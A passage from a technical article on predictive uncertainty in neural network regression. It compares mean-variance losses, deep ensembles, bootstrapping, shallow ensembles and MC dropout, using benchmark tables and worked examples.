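A stricter remedy prevents the variance from influencing the mean at all. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, train the two outputs together with this loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\lfloor\mu\rfloor)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

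The first term trains the mean with squared error. The other two train the variance, with the mean held constant. The variance output takes the shared layers' features as input, but its gradients don't update those layers. Given the same random numbers, the mean therefore gets the same updates as in a network without a variance output, so the two networks predict the same means after training.

Stirn and colleagues tested this on eleven benchmarks, with targets rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On Naval, the RMSE was 0.533 with the ordinary NLL, 0.159 with β = 0.5, 0.026 with β = 1 and 0.025 with the separated loss. But an accurate mean does not guarantee a good variance. On Boston housing, the separated loss had the best RMSE, 0.304 against 0.374 for the ordinary NLL, but a much worse NLL, 17.4 against 2.04. Stirn and colleagues still count their method as best or tied for best in likelihood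 on all eleven data sets, because they exclude any method whose mean is significantly less accurate than a mean-only network's.

Jordahn and colleagues describe another weakness, which arises when one input determines the mean and a different input determines the noise. A network trained only to predict the mean need not retain information about the second input, so its features may be useless for predicting the variance. Their results fit this explanation. On all ten molecular properties in their comparison, the separated loss had a worse NLL than the ordinary one, even after rescaling. For free energy, the NLL was −1.48 with the separated loss and −2.84 with the ordinary one.

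Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further and give uncertain points more pull instead of less. They study data in which some targets are rare, such as photographs of very old people in a data set for estimating age. Rare targets tend to have large errors, so the ordinary NLL gives them little pull. The new loss for the mean is

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+w(y)\lfloor\sigma\rfloor\right)(y-\mu)^2$$

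where w(y) is larger for rarer targets. A separate loss trains the variance, again with the mean held constant. On the rare ages in one data set, the average absolute error fell from 13.4 years to 10.8. On rare targets in a protein data set, it fell from 7.4 to 4.2.

The comparison used squared error as its baseline rather than the NLL, and the new loss also gives rare targets extra weight because they are rare, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the mean and the variance. The scores measure only the mean, not whether the variances were right. If a large σ reflects real noise, this weighting is the opposite of the one that helped with the two thermometers.

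### Warm-up and separate penalties

The oldest remedy, from Nix and Weigend themselves, is to start training with a warm-up that holds the variance constant and fits only the mean. The mean then fits reasonably well in most places before the variance starts to adapt. Sluijterman and colleagues found that this warm-up was enough for a network to learn the sine wave.

They also varied the penalty on large weights, which keeps a fitted function smooth. Most methods apply one penalty to the whole network, although the noise often varies more smoothly than the mean. Sluijterman and colleagues used separate networks for the mean and the variance and chose the penalties by cross-validation, which tests them on parts of the data left out of training. The table gives their RMSE on two data sets.

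| Training | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, same penalty | 2.20 | 8.87 |
| Warm-up, same penalty | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No warm-up, separate penalties | 0.47 | 3.31 |
| Warm-up, separate penalties | 0.51 | 0.92 |

With both changes, the NLL also improved, from 1.25 to 0.74 on Energy and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Yacht. Other data sets gained less or nothing, and on Kin8nm a warm-up with the same penalty raised the RMSE from 0.072 to 0.077. After the warm-up, it made little difference whether the mean stayed fixed or continued to train along with the variance. If searching for the best penalties takes too much computation, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest a penalty on the variance about ten times as strong as the one on the mean.

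### Is the training failure common?

Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not reproduce the poor means in their 2026 experiments. They trained until the mean stopped improving on held-out data and then rescaled the variances. Networks trained with the ordinary NLL were about as accurate as networks with a constant variance. Their average absolute errors were 4.86 and 4.88 years, respectively, for estimating ages from face photographs, and 0.291 and 0.308 on California housing data. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies often stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was best, which can be long before the mean stops improving.

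This can't explain the failure on the sine wave, where 10 million updates were not enough. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, and larger networks also did better on the sine wave, so the failure may occur mainly with small networks and nearly noise-free targets. The warm-up requires little extra work and guards against the failure whether or not that is true.

Their own method avoids joint training. They first train an ordinary network to predict the mean and freeze it. Then, on held-out data, they fit a variance output to each layer, using a weighted sum of the layer's features followed by a softplus. They use held-out data because the variances collapse when fitted on training data. The final forecast is an equally weighted mixture of one Gaussian per layer, all with the same mean.

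This gave an NLL of −3.16 for the free energy, against −2.84 for the ordinary NLL with rescaling. For one of the other energies, the method needed only 200 held-out molecules to outperform the jointly trained networks. It did worse on polarisability (−1.04 against −1.36), but the frozen mean was also much less accurate there. The method also works on networks that would take too much compute to retrain. On UMA, a chemistry model trained on more than 100 million examples, it improved the NLL from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36.

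### The 2017 benchmark as an ablation

The version of the deep ensemble paper published in 2017 includes a regression ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time to measure what each part contributes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ten public data sets and small networks with a single hidden layer, usually of 50 units. They trained each network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged most results over 20 random train-test splits.

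The table below lists NLLs. The first two columns are for networks trained with squared error, where the spread of the networks' predictions is the whole predictive variance. The next two are for mean-variance networks, first a single network and then an ensemble of five. The last column is for MC dropout.

| Data set | Five networks, spread alone | Ten networks, spread alone | One mean-variance network | Five mean-variance networks | MC dropout |
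|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 | −3.80 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

On the other three data sets, the five mean-variance networks scored 0.94 on Wine against 0.93 for MC dropout, 1.18 on Yacht against 1.55, and 3.35 on Year Prediction against 3.59.

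On Boston housing, one network with a noise output had an NLL of 2.55, compared with 17.28 for five networks without one. Using five networks with a noise output lowered the NLL only to 2.41. The same pattern holds on every other data set in the table except Naval. Ten networks without a noise output did better than five mainly because five predictions sometimes lie very close together by chance, and the resulting tiny variance can make the NLL very large.

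A score of 17.28 is roughly what a constant standard deviation of $500 would give on the Boston data, where the RMSE was $3,090. The stated standard deviation was therefore about a sixth of the typical error.

Naval is the exception, since the spread alone did as well there as a learned variance. Its data come from a computer simulation of a ship's engine, so there is probably very little noise to learn, and most of the error comes from the fit.

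Coverage on Year Prediction shows the same problem. The task is to estimate a song's release year from features of its sound, using data on about 515,000 songs. Intervals based on the spread of five networks trained with squared error should have contained 80% of the true years but contained only about 20%. If the errors were Gaussian, the standard deviations would have to be about five times as large to give 80% coverage. With so many songs, the networks agree closely on the average year for a given sound, but songs that sound alike still come from different years. Ensembles of mean-variance networks were well calibrated on the same data.

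The ablation doesn't test the spread plus a constant noise variance, which would have been a fairer comparison. We can roughly estimate how it might have done, because a forecast with a constant standard deviation equal to its own RMSE has an NLL of 1.42 + log(RMSE). For the squared-error networks on Boston housing, that is 2.55, the same as for the mean-variance network. On the power plant data it is 2.83, against 2.82 for the mean-variance network. These estimates are slightly generous because they use the test errors, but they suggest that almost any sensible noise variance would have removed most of the 17.28 and the 35.78 on these two data sets. On Energy, a constant gives 1.90 against 1.61, so letting the noise vary with the input helped there.

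Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs with small changes chosen to increase the loss. It made little difference to a single mean-variance network, except on the Naval dataset, where the NLL worsened from −5.65 to −4.08.

The noise output often made the mean less accurate, as the RMSE values show.

| Data set | Five networks, squared error | One mean-variance network | Five mean-variance networks | MC dropout |
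|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Concrete | 5.73 | 6.08 | 6.03 | 5.23 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 1.66 |
| Kin8nm | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Naval | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Power plant | 4.08 | 4.10 | 4.11 | 4.02 |
| Protein | 4.49 | 4.64 | 4.71 | 4.36 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Yacht | 2.78 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Year Prediction | 8.92 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.85 |

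Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the slightly worse RMSE to training for the NLL instead of squared error. They trained the mean and variance together, without a warm-up. Their RMSE of 2.11 for one network on Energy is close to the 2.25 and 2.20 that Seitzer's and Sluijterman's groups later obtained with the same kind of training. Both groups reduced it to about half or less, so the members of the 2017 ensembles could probably have been considerably better. Stirn and colleagues report that their separated loss also significantly improved deep ensembles and MC dropout.

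### The comparison with MC dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied the dropout results from Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), which used the same data sets and network size. The two methods differed in their noise variance as well as in how they produced multiple predictions. Gal and Ghahramani added a constant noise variance, chosen with validation data, to the variance of the predictions across passes, whereas the deep ensemble's noise variance depended on the input.

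A single mean-variance network had a lower (better) NLL than MC dropout on Energy (1.61 against 1.99), Kin8nm (−1.11 against −0.95) and Naval (−5.65 against −3.80). The noise output therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the deep ensemble's lead over MC dropout on Energy and Kin8nm, and for all of it on Naval. On Boston housing, Concrete and the power plant data, MC dropout did better than the single network and about as well as the ensemble.

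The dropout scores are close to what a constant standard deviation would give. If that standard deviation equals the RMSE, the NLL is 1.42 + log(RMSE). This matches the reported NLL to within 0.07 on the eight data sets where the RMSE is large enough that rounding has little effect. On Protein, both are 2.89. The spread of the passes apparently added little information about which predictions were worse. Because the networks were so small, Gal and Ghahramani used very low dropout rates, 0.05 and 0.005, so the passes may have differed very little. A fairer test would give the dropout network a noise output too, as Kendall and Gal did in 2017.

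The dropout networks also trained for ten times as many epochs as each member of the ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani later added results for even longer training and for a second hidden layer. With two hidden layers, dropout had a better NLL than the ensemble on Boston housing (2.34) and Concrete (2.82), though the ensemble's networks had only one hidden layer. The ensemble still had the better NLL on Energy, Kin8nm, Naval and Yacht.

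The error bars also need correcting. In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani reported that their standard errors had been too large by a factor of 4.5, but the 2017 table still contains the old values. The RMSE on Boston housing, for example, should be 2.97 ± 0.19, not 2.97 ± 0.85. The data were randomly divided 20 times, and 4.5 is close to the square root of 20, so the old figures were probably standard deviations across the divisions.

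The ensemble's error bars are about as large as dropout's old ones. If they are also standard deviations, the standard errors are much smaller and some apparent ties are real differences. Chance would then be very unlikely to explain dropout's lower RMSE on Concrete (5.23 against 6.03) or the ensemble's lower NLL on Energy.

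## Ensembles of separately trained networks

The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, so only randomness in training can make their predictions differ. The spread of their predictions therefore does not include the variation that a different architecture or training set would cause.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set out the method in a few steps:

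1. Choose one architecture with a mean output and a noise variance output, and a number of members. The default is five.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member on the whole training set, in its own random order, by minimising the NLL. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training.
5. For a new input, run every member and combine the outputs with the mixture formula.

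Adversarial training makes a shifted copy x′ of each training input x and keeps the same target:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Training then minimises the sum of the losses at x and x′. By default, ε is 1% of the range of each input variable. If floor areas run from 30 to 230 square metres, the copy of a house is 2 square metres larger or smaller, whichever increases the loss. This is meant to make predictions change smoothly between neighbouring inputs, but the 2017 benchmark showed little benefit for regression.

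Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, although deep ensembles outperform other methods by less once their individual members are calibrated.

Users often adapt the recipe. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to imitate simulations of a car's bumper beam. The random seeds 0 to 9 set both the starting weights and the data order. The networks did not predict a noise variance, and the reported band was the mean of their predictions plus or minus two standard deviations. Leaving out noise is easier to defend for a simulation than for house prices, because rerunning a simulation usually gives nearly the same answer.

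An ensemble may need only one source of randomness, either the starting weights or the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested this on language models, with five training runs for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Ensembles that varied just one gained most of the benefit of varying both.

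### Why resampling the data hurt

Bootstrap resampling, or bagging, is an older way to make members differ. From a training set of N examples, each member receives N random draws with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others never appear. The chance that a particular example appears at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

With 1,000 houses, a member sees about 632 of them.

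Resampling is useful for a method that has no randomness of its own. Fitting a straight line to the same points twice gives the same line, so the fits differ only if the data change. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, so resampling mainly removes 37% of the distinct examples from each network's training set, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

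*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) compared bootstrapped ensembles with ensembles trained on all the data, using simulated versions of eight regression benchmarks. The bootstrapped ensembles often had an RMSE about 20% higher.

### What the spread measures

Member m's prediction can be written as the average target for the input, m(x), plus three errors:

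$$\mu_m(x) = m(x) + b(x) + c(x) + e_m(x)$$

The bias b(x) is the average error over many data sets and training runs. The data error c(x) comes from the particular training set, and the training error e_m(x) comes from the member's starting weights and data order. Because b(x) and c(x) are the same for all members, they cancel in the differences between members, as the common errors did in the river-flow forecasts. The spread therefore estimates only the variance of e_m(x).

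Suppose houses in a village typically sell for 300 thousand dollars, with a noise standard deviation of 20 thousand. The training data contain only a few sales there, and by chance those prices were about 40 thousand too high. Five networks fit those sales and predict 338, 341, 340, 342 and 339 thousand. Their mean is 340 and their standard deviation is only 1.4. Even with the correct noise variance, the predictive standard deviation is 20.05, and the 95% interval, from 301 to 379, will contain only about 49% of future sale prices.

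A different set of sales would probably have given a different answer, so this is a data error. Bias is harder to detect. If a strong penalty on large weights prevents every network from following a sudden jump in price at a school boundary, retraining them on new data would lead to the same mistake.

### How much a new data set would add

Averaging M members divides the variance of the training error by M, as *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* shows, but it leaves the data error unchanged. The variance of the ensemble's mean is therefore

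$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_*) = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{M}$$

Sluijterman and colleagues measured both parts. They fitted decision-tree models to real benchmark datasets and treated those models as the true function and noise variance, so they could draw new targets for the same inputs. They trained fifty networks on identical targets to measure the training variance, and fifty on fresh targets to measure the total. The table shows the training variance, the rest of the total, and the resulting variance of a five-member average.

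| Simulated data set | Training variance | Data variance | Variance of an average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.52 | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| Concrete | 6.45 | 6.58 | 7.87 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Kin8nm (× 1,000) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The mixture formula adds the training variance without dividing it by M. For five members, this happens to compensate for the missing data variance, and the first and last columns differ by less than a third. The match depends on the number of members. With 100 members on Boston housing, the variance of the average would fall to 0.94, while the spread would stay near 1.52. None of these figures includes bias, which was large for some inputs.

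The data variance's share also depends on the amount of training data. In a simulation of the Protein data, the data variance was the larger part with fewer than 5,000 training points and remained substantial with many more. It fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points, which is slower than the 1/n rate that standard theory predicts.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that training randomness contributed more uncertainty than resampling the data in four classification tasks. They measured uncertainty with an information-based quantity instead of variance. The contribution from resampling was 11% as large as that from training randomness for a set of 50,000 small photographs and 66% as large for 900 images of skin lesions. They cite a 2025 regression study by Jiménez and colleagues that also found training randomness is often the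 larger source. The Protein result is a reason not to rely on this pattern with a few thousand examples or fewer.

Sluijterman and colleagues propose estimating the data variance without giving any member less data. They save a copy of each network after 70% of its training. Once the network is fully trained, they use its mean and noise variance to simulate a new target for every training input, then train the saved copy on these targets for the remaining 30%. Starting from a late copy keeps the network near the same solution, so the change in its prediction mostly reflects the new targets. The method needs 30% more training and twice as many network evaluations per prediction.

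They tested 80% intervals for the true function, using 100 simulated data sets. On the Concrete data, coverage at individual inputs typically differed from 80% by 29 percentage points for an ordinary deep ensemble and by 16 for the new method. For intervals meant to contain a new target, the typical difference fell only from 12 points to 9, because noise accounts for more of their width. Like an ordinary ensemble, the new method cannot detect bias.

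### Very wide networks

For networks with very many units in each layer, the spread of an ensemble's predictions can be traced mathematically to the starting weights. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed such networks trained with squared error until they fit their targets. Each weight moves very little during this training, so the network behaves almost like linear regression on fixed features. For each input, these features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight before training.

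With a single training input X and target Y, the trained output at a new input x is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + q\left[Y-f_0(X)\right]$$

Here f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, and q measures how strongly a correction at X carries over to x. At x = X, q is 1 and the output is exactly Y.

Let Y be 1 and q be 0.5. One network initially outputs 0.4 at X and −0.2 at x, so after training it predicts −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 at x. Another initially outputs −0.6 at X and 0.8 at x, so after training it predicts 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6 at x. Both fit the training target perfectly, but their predictions at x differ by 1.5. The difference was 1.0 before training, and in this case the corrections carried over from X increased it.

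In an infinitely wide network, the features are the same for every member and only f₀ varies. With many training inputs X, q becomes a row of numbers Q, and the variance over members is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = K(x,x) + Q\,K(X,X)\,Q^\top - 2\,Q\,K(X,x)$$

where K is the covariance of the outputs before training. With one training input, an initial variance of 1 everywhere, a correlation of 0.5 between the two initial outputs and q = 0.5, the variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. For a closer input, with a correlation of 0.9 and q = 0.9, it is 0.19.

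The targets do not appear in this formula. In the infinite limit, the spread depends on where the training inputs lie and is the same whether the true function is smooth or jagged. It also depends on the scale of the untrained network's output. Doubling that scale would quadruple the variance without changing the average prediction. The spread can therefore rank inputs by their distance from the data and still be too large or too small.

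In networks of finite width h, the features also vary between members. Kobayashi and colleagues derive an approximation with separate terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx V_{\text{function}} + V_{\text{features}} + V_{\text{both}} + V_{\text{cov}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

V_function is the finite-width version of the formula above. V_features is the variance that would remain if every network started with an output of zero everywhere, and it does depend on the targets. V_both comes from the interaction between the initial function and the features, and V_cov from the covariance between the variations they each cause. V_features, V_both and V_cov shrink in proportion to 1/h, and V_rest in proportion to 1/h².

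They tested the approximation with 100 linearised networks at each of several widths and depths, trained on 100 images. The terms shrank at the predicted rates, even in networks deeper than those the proof covers. In a two-dimensional regression problem, V_function grew with distance from the training points, while V_features depended on the angle to them.

They also removed one source of variation at a time from ordinary networks. Subtracting each network's initial function leaves the variation from features. Starting all members from the same weights and adding a different untrained function to each leaves the variation from the initial function. They scored the variance by the probability that it was higher for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5.

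| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Features only | Initial function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.971 | 0.937 | 0.978 |
| Small photographs | House numbers | 0.516 | 0.562 | 0.509 |
| Small photographs | Scenes | 0.789 | 0.691 | 0.758 |

Neither source was consistently more useful. In a much larger network, subtracting the initial function improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar images. Detection scores depend only on the ranking of the variances, so they do not show whether a regression network's standard deviation is the right size.

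### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, and the prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, but Hoffmann and Elster give assumptions under which the same formulas approximate a Bayesian prediction.

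They assume Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each weight. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then

$$\sum_{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma_\theta^2(x_n)+\frac{(y_n-\mu_\theta(x_n))^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2(x_n)}\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

This is the usual training loss with a penalty on large weights, so each fully trained member sits at a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with M equal spikes, one at each member's weights, gives the deep ensemble's mixture. Hoffmann and Elster attribute the good results of ensembles to the fact that they cover several peaks, while many other approximations describe the region around only one.

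The spikes are a crude approximation because they have no width, so the ensemble leaves out the many weights near each peak that also fit the data well. Hoffmann and Elster trained ten networks on 200 points with a noise standard deviation of 10. The 95% intervals for new targets had nearly perfect coverage, but the intervals for the true function contained it at fewer than 60% of the test inputs.

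They then replaced each spike with a Gaussian over the weights of the last layer, whose width they calculated after training. The new intervals contained the true function everywhere, so they were somewhat too wide. On a toxicity data set with 437 training examples, this raised the ratio of function variance to noise variance from 0.030 to 0.088. On a data set of 463,715 songs, the ratio stayed at 0.024. Overall coverage of new targets did not change on any of their four real data sets, because most of the variance was noise.

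Other objections concern the Bayesian interpretation itself. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. Jain and Bates note that standard Bayesian formulas do not include the randomness of training, which is the only source of variation among the members of a deep ensemble. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that none of the usual explanations, including the Bayesian ones, fully accounts for why the intervals should be calibrated.

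If the distribution of untrained functions is the prior and the targets have no noise, Bayesian updating gives the same variance formula as the wide-network limit, but with q equal to K(x,X)/K(X,X). Training generally leads to a different q. With initial variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the Bayesian variance is 0.75, while an ensemble whose features give q = 0.8 has a variance of 0.84. The Bayesian q minimises the formula, so in this limit a large ensemble's variance is never below the Bayesian variance for that prior. This comparison doesn't show whether the prior is reasonable, since the usual starting weights were chosen to make training work well.

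### Larger members and members pushed apart

The spread depends on members' differences, which training can encourage or discourage. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* tested both approaches on nearly 600 classification ensembles, using four kinds of reward or penalty for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and discouraging it often did not harm the large ones. Large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions, and members can differ on those only if some members predict worse.

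The same arithmetic applies to regression. Suppose five members all correctly predict 10, and a reward for disagreement moves them to 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their average is still right, but the typical member is worse. The predictive variance has also risen by 2 for no reason connected with the data, so the modeller's choice of reward determines the standard deviation. Training only the average to be accurate is risky too, because one member can be 1,000 too high and another 1,000 too low without increasing the training loss. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* cites work by Jeffares and colleagues in which joint training led to degenerate solutions even in regression.

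Better networks also tend to disagree less. In a comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles drawn from 304 trained networks, mixing architectures helped slightly, but using more powerful members helped much more, even though their predictions were more alike. However, *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* reports that when networks were already far larger than needed to fit the training data, making them larger worsened the ensemble's loss, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Longer training had a similar effect, so stopping early can help.

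A smaller spread is accurate if training randomness has fallen, but the data error and the bias may not fall with it. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that predict from connected data, such as readings from linked road sensors. In regression, the spread was far smaller than the noise variance. When the test inputs shifted away from the training data, errors grew but the members still agreed, and ensembling improved the NLL by less than 3%. On a traffic data set, a Gaussian process, which calculates its variance directly from similarities between inputs, estimated much higher epistemic uncertainty and had a better NLL.

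### Members that share most of their weights

A shallow ensemble takes much less computation than separate networks because its members share every layer except the last. The shared layers run once to produce a list of features, and each member computes its prediction as a single weighted sum of those features.

Ensemble members that share every layer except the last can't give different predictions for two inputs if the shared layers give both the same features. For example, if a lighthouse and a block of flats get the same features, each last layer will predict the same price for both, and the spread of predictions will also be the same, however many last layers the ensemble has.

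In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied the method in simulations of atoms. Their networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the derivatives of that energy with respect to the atoms' positions give the forces. The five data sets cover water, barium titanate, disordered carbon, a small protein-like molecule and an ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid at room temperature).

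Unlike in a deep ensemble, all members train together, and the variance in the NLL is the spread of their predictions. Training therefore adjusts the spread to match the errors, whatever their source. The spread measures more than training randomness, and there is no separate noise variance to add.

Schäfer and colleagues score the standard deviations on a relative scale. A constant standard deviation equal to the RMSE scores 0%, a standard deviation equal to the actual error of every prediction scores 100%, and anything worse than the constant scores below zero. For energies, shallow ensembles scored between 4.7% and 73.8% on the five data sets. A method that needs less compute, which trains one network with squared error and then calculates the uncertainty of its last layer, had negative scores on three of the five.

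Its worst score was −77.5%, on the ionic liquid. Some arrangements with unusually low density had large errors but small predicted standard deviations, because the shared layers gave them nearly the same features as ordinary arrangements. Retraining only the last layers with the NLL lowered the score to −137.6%, but retraining all the layers raised it to 65.6%.

Good standard deviations for energies did not guarantee good ones for forces. The next table compares the force scores of ensembles trained with the NLL on energies alone, whose force variances were then rescaled using held-out data, and ensembles trained with the NLL on both energies and forces.

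| Data set | NLL on energies only | NLL on energies and forces |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-like molecule | 11.2% | 36.8% |
| Water | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Barium titanate | 45.1% | 69.3% |
| Ionic liquid | −41.6% | 59.6% |
| Carbon | −9.4% | 5.4% |

In the ionic liquid, the energy-only ensemble gave standard deviations that were too small for boron and fluorine atoms but about right for the rest, so no single rescaling factor could correct them all. Training on both energies and forces improved every force score but sometimes made the energy predictions less accurate. Compared with squared-error training, the average absolute energy error rose from 1.2 to 2.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for water, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for barium titanate.

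It also removed much of the saving in computation, because the program must calculate the forces separately for every member at each training step, even though the members share most of their weights. Training 32 members on the ionic liquid was 2.7, 6.9 and 17 times slower than training a single network for the three architectures tested.

A schedule designed to shorten training first uses the NLL on energies and squared error on forces, then briefly retrains all the layers with the NLL on both. The results were close to those of using the NLL on both from the start, and training took up to 96% less time. The time saved depended on the problem, and the fastest architecture showed no saving on the smallest molecule.

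Schäfer and colleagues tried ensembles of 4 to 64 members and found that 32 were enough on all their data sets, judging by scores averaged over three training runs. Individual runs varied more, and on barium titanate even an ensemble of 64 was occasionally miscalibrated. Because all 64 members share their early layers and one training run, they can fail together, so repeating the training with another random seed is worthwhile before relying on the standard deviation.

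## Repeated passes through one network with dropout

MC dropout needs only one trained network, and an existing network will work if it was trained with dropout. The passes differ only in which units are switched off, so the spread of their predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate and how much each unit contributes to the prediction.

### The algorithm

1. Train the network with dropout. For each training example, set each unit to zero with probability p, the drop probability, and divide the surviving units by 1 − p so that the expected value of every unit stays the same.
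2. For a new input, leave dropout on and run the network T times, each time with a new mask (a random choice of which units to drop).
3. Average the T outputs to get the predictive mean.
4. Compute the variance of the T outputs and add a constant noise variance, 1/τ.

Writing f_t(x) for the output of pass t, the two results are

$$\mu_*=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x),\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t(x)-\mu_*\right)^2$$

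This is the formula for an ensemble, with passes in place of members and one constant in place of the average noise variance.

Programs usually draw a separate dropout mask for every input, which works for error bars on individual predictions but not on totals. Suppose a user wants the total price of 100 houses, and each predicted price has a dropout standard deviation of $10,000. With separate masks, the deviations partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of $100,000. Using the same mask for all 100 houses within a pass keeps any errors they share, so the standard deviation of the total can be as high as $1 million.

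### The noise variance

The quantity τ is the precision, the inverse of the noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani derive a formula that connects it to the training settings:

$$\tau=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

N is the number of training examples and λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. The prior length-scale, l, is roughly the distance over which the modeller expects the function to change noticeably. The formula assumes that the training loss is half the squared error. If the loss is the full squared error, the formula has no factor of 2.

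The original paper uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, while most software uses it for the probability of dropping one. If the drop probability is 0.1, using it in place of the keep probability of 0.9 makes the noise variance nine times too large.

With 1,000 examples, a weight decay of 0.0001, a length-scale of 1 and a drop probability of 0.1, τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is 0.22. With 10,000 examples and the same settings, the noise variance becomes 2.2, although the data are no noisier. The formula is more useful for choosing the weight decay from a given noise variance. The weight decay should then fall in proportion to 1/N, because the prior should matter less as data accumulate.

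Gal and Ghahramani used it that way in their benchmark. They fixed the length-scale at 0.01 for most data sets and searched automatically for the τ with the best likelihood on validation data. The formula then gave the weight decay. A simpler way to estimate the noise variance is to subtract the average spread from the average squared error on held-out examples. If the average spread is 0.09 and the average squared error is 0.34, the estimate is 0.25.

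A learned noise variance, averaged over the passes, can replace the constant 1/τ. *NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kendall and Gal (2017) combined MC dropout with Nix and Weigend's mean-variance network, so that each pass outputs a mean and a noise variance.

This version can count some of the spread between masks twice. Dropout is on during training, so the squared errors that the noise output is trained to match already include that spread. If the true noise variance is 0.25 and the spread is 0.09, the noise output tends towards 0.34, and adding the spread again gives 0.43. The excess is small when the noise variance is much larger than the spread.

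### The average of the passes and a single ordinary pass

Dropout is usually switched off after training, so the network makes one prediction with every unit present. Some older programs multiply the weights by 1 − p after training instead of rescaling the surviving units during training, which has the same effect.

For a network with only linear operations, this single pass gives exactly the expected output of the random passes. For other networks, the two can differ. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two earlier units send it +3 and −3, and the drop probability is 0.5. In the ordinary pass, these sum to zero, so the ReLU outputs 0. In a random pass, dropout doubles each surviving unit's value to +6 or −6. The ReLU outputs 6 if only the positive unit survives, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average over many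 passes is therefore 1.5.

In practice the difference is often small. Gal and Ghahramani observed a lower RMSE when they averaged passes than when they used one pass with scaled weights. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods on the standard benchmarks. On Boston housing, the RMSE was 3.06 for the average and 3.13 for the single pass, with standard errors of about 0.2. On Concrete, both RMSEs were 5.42.

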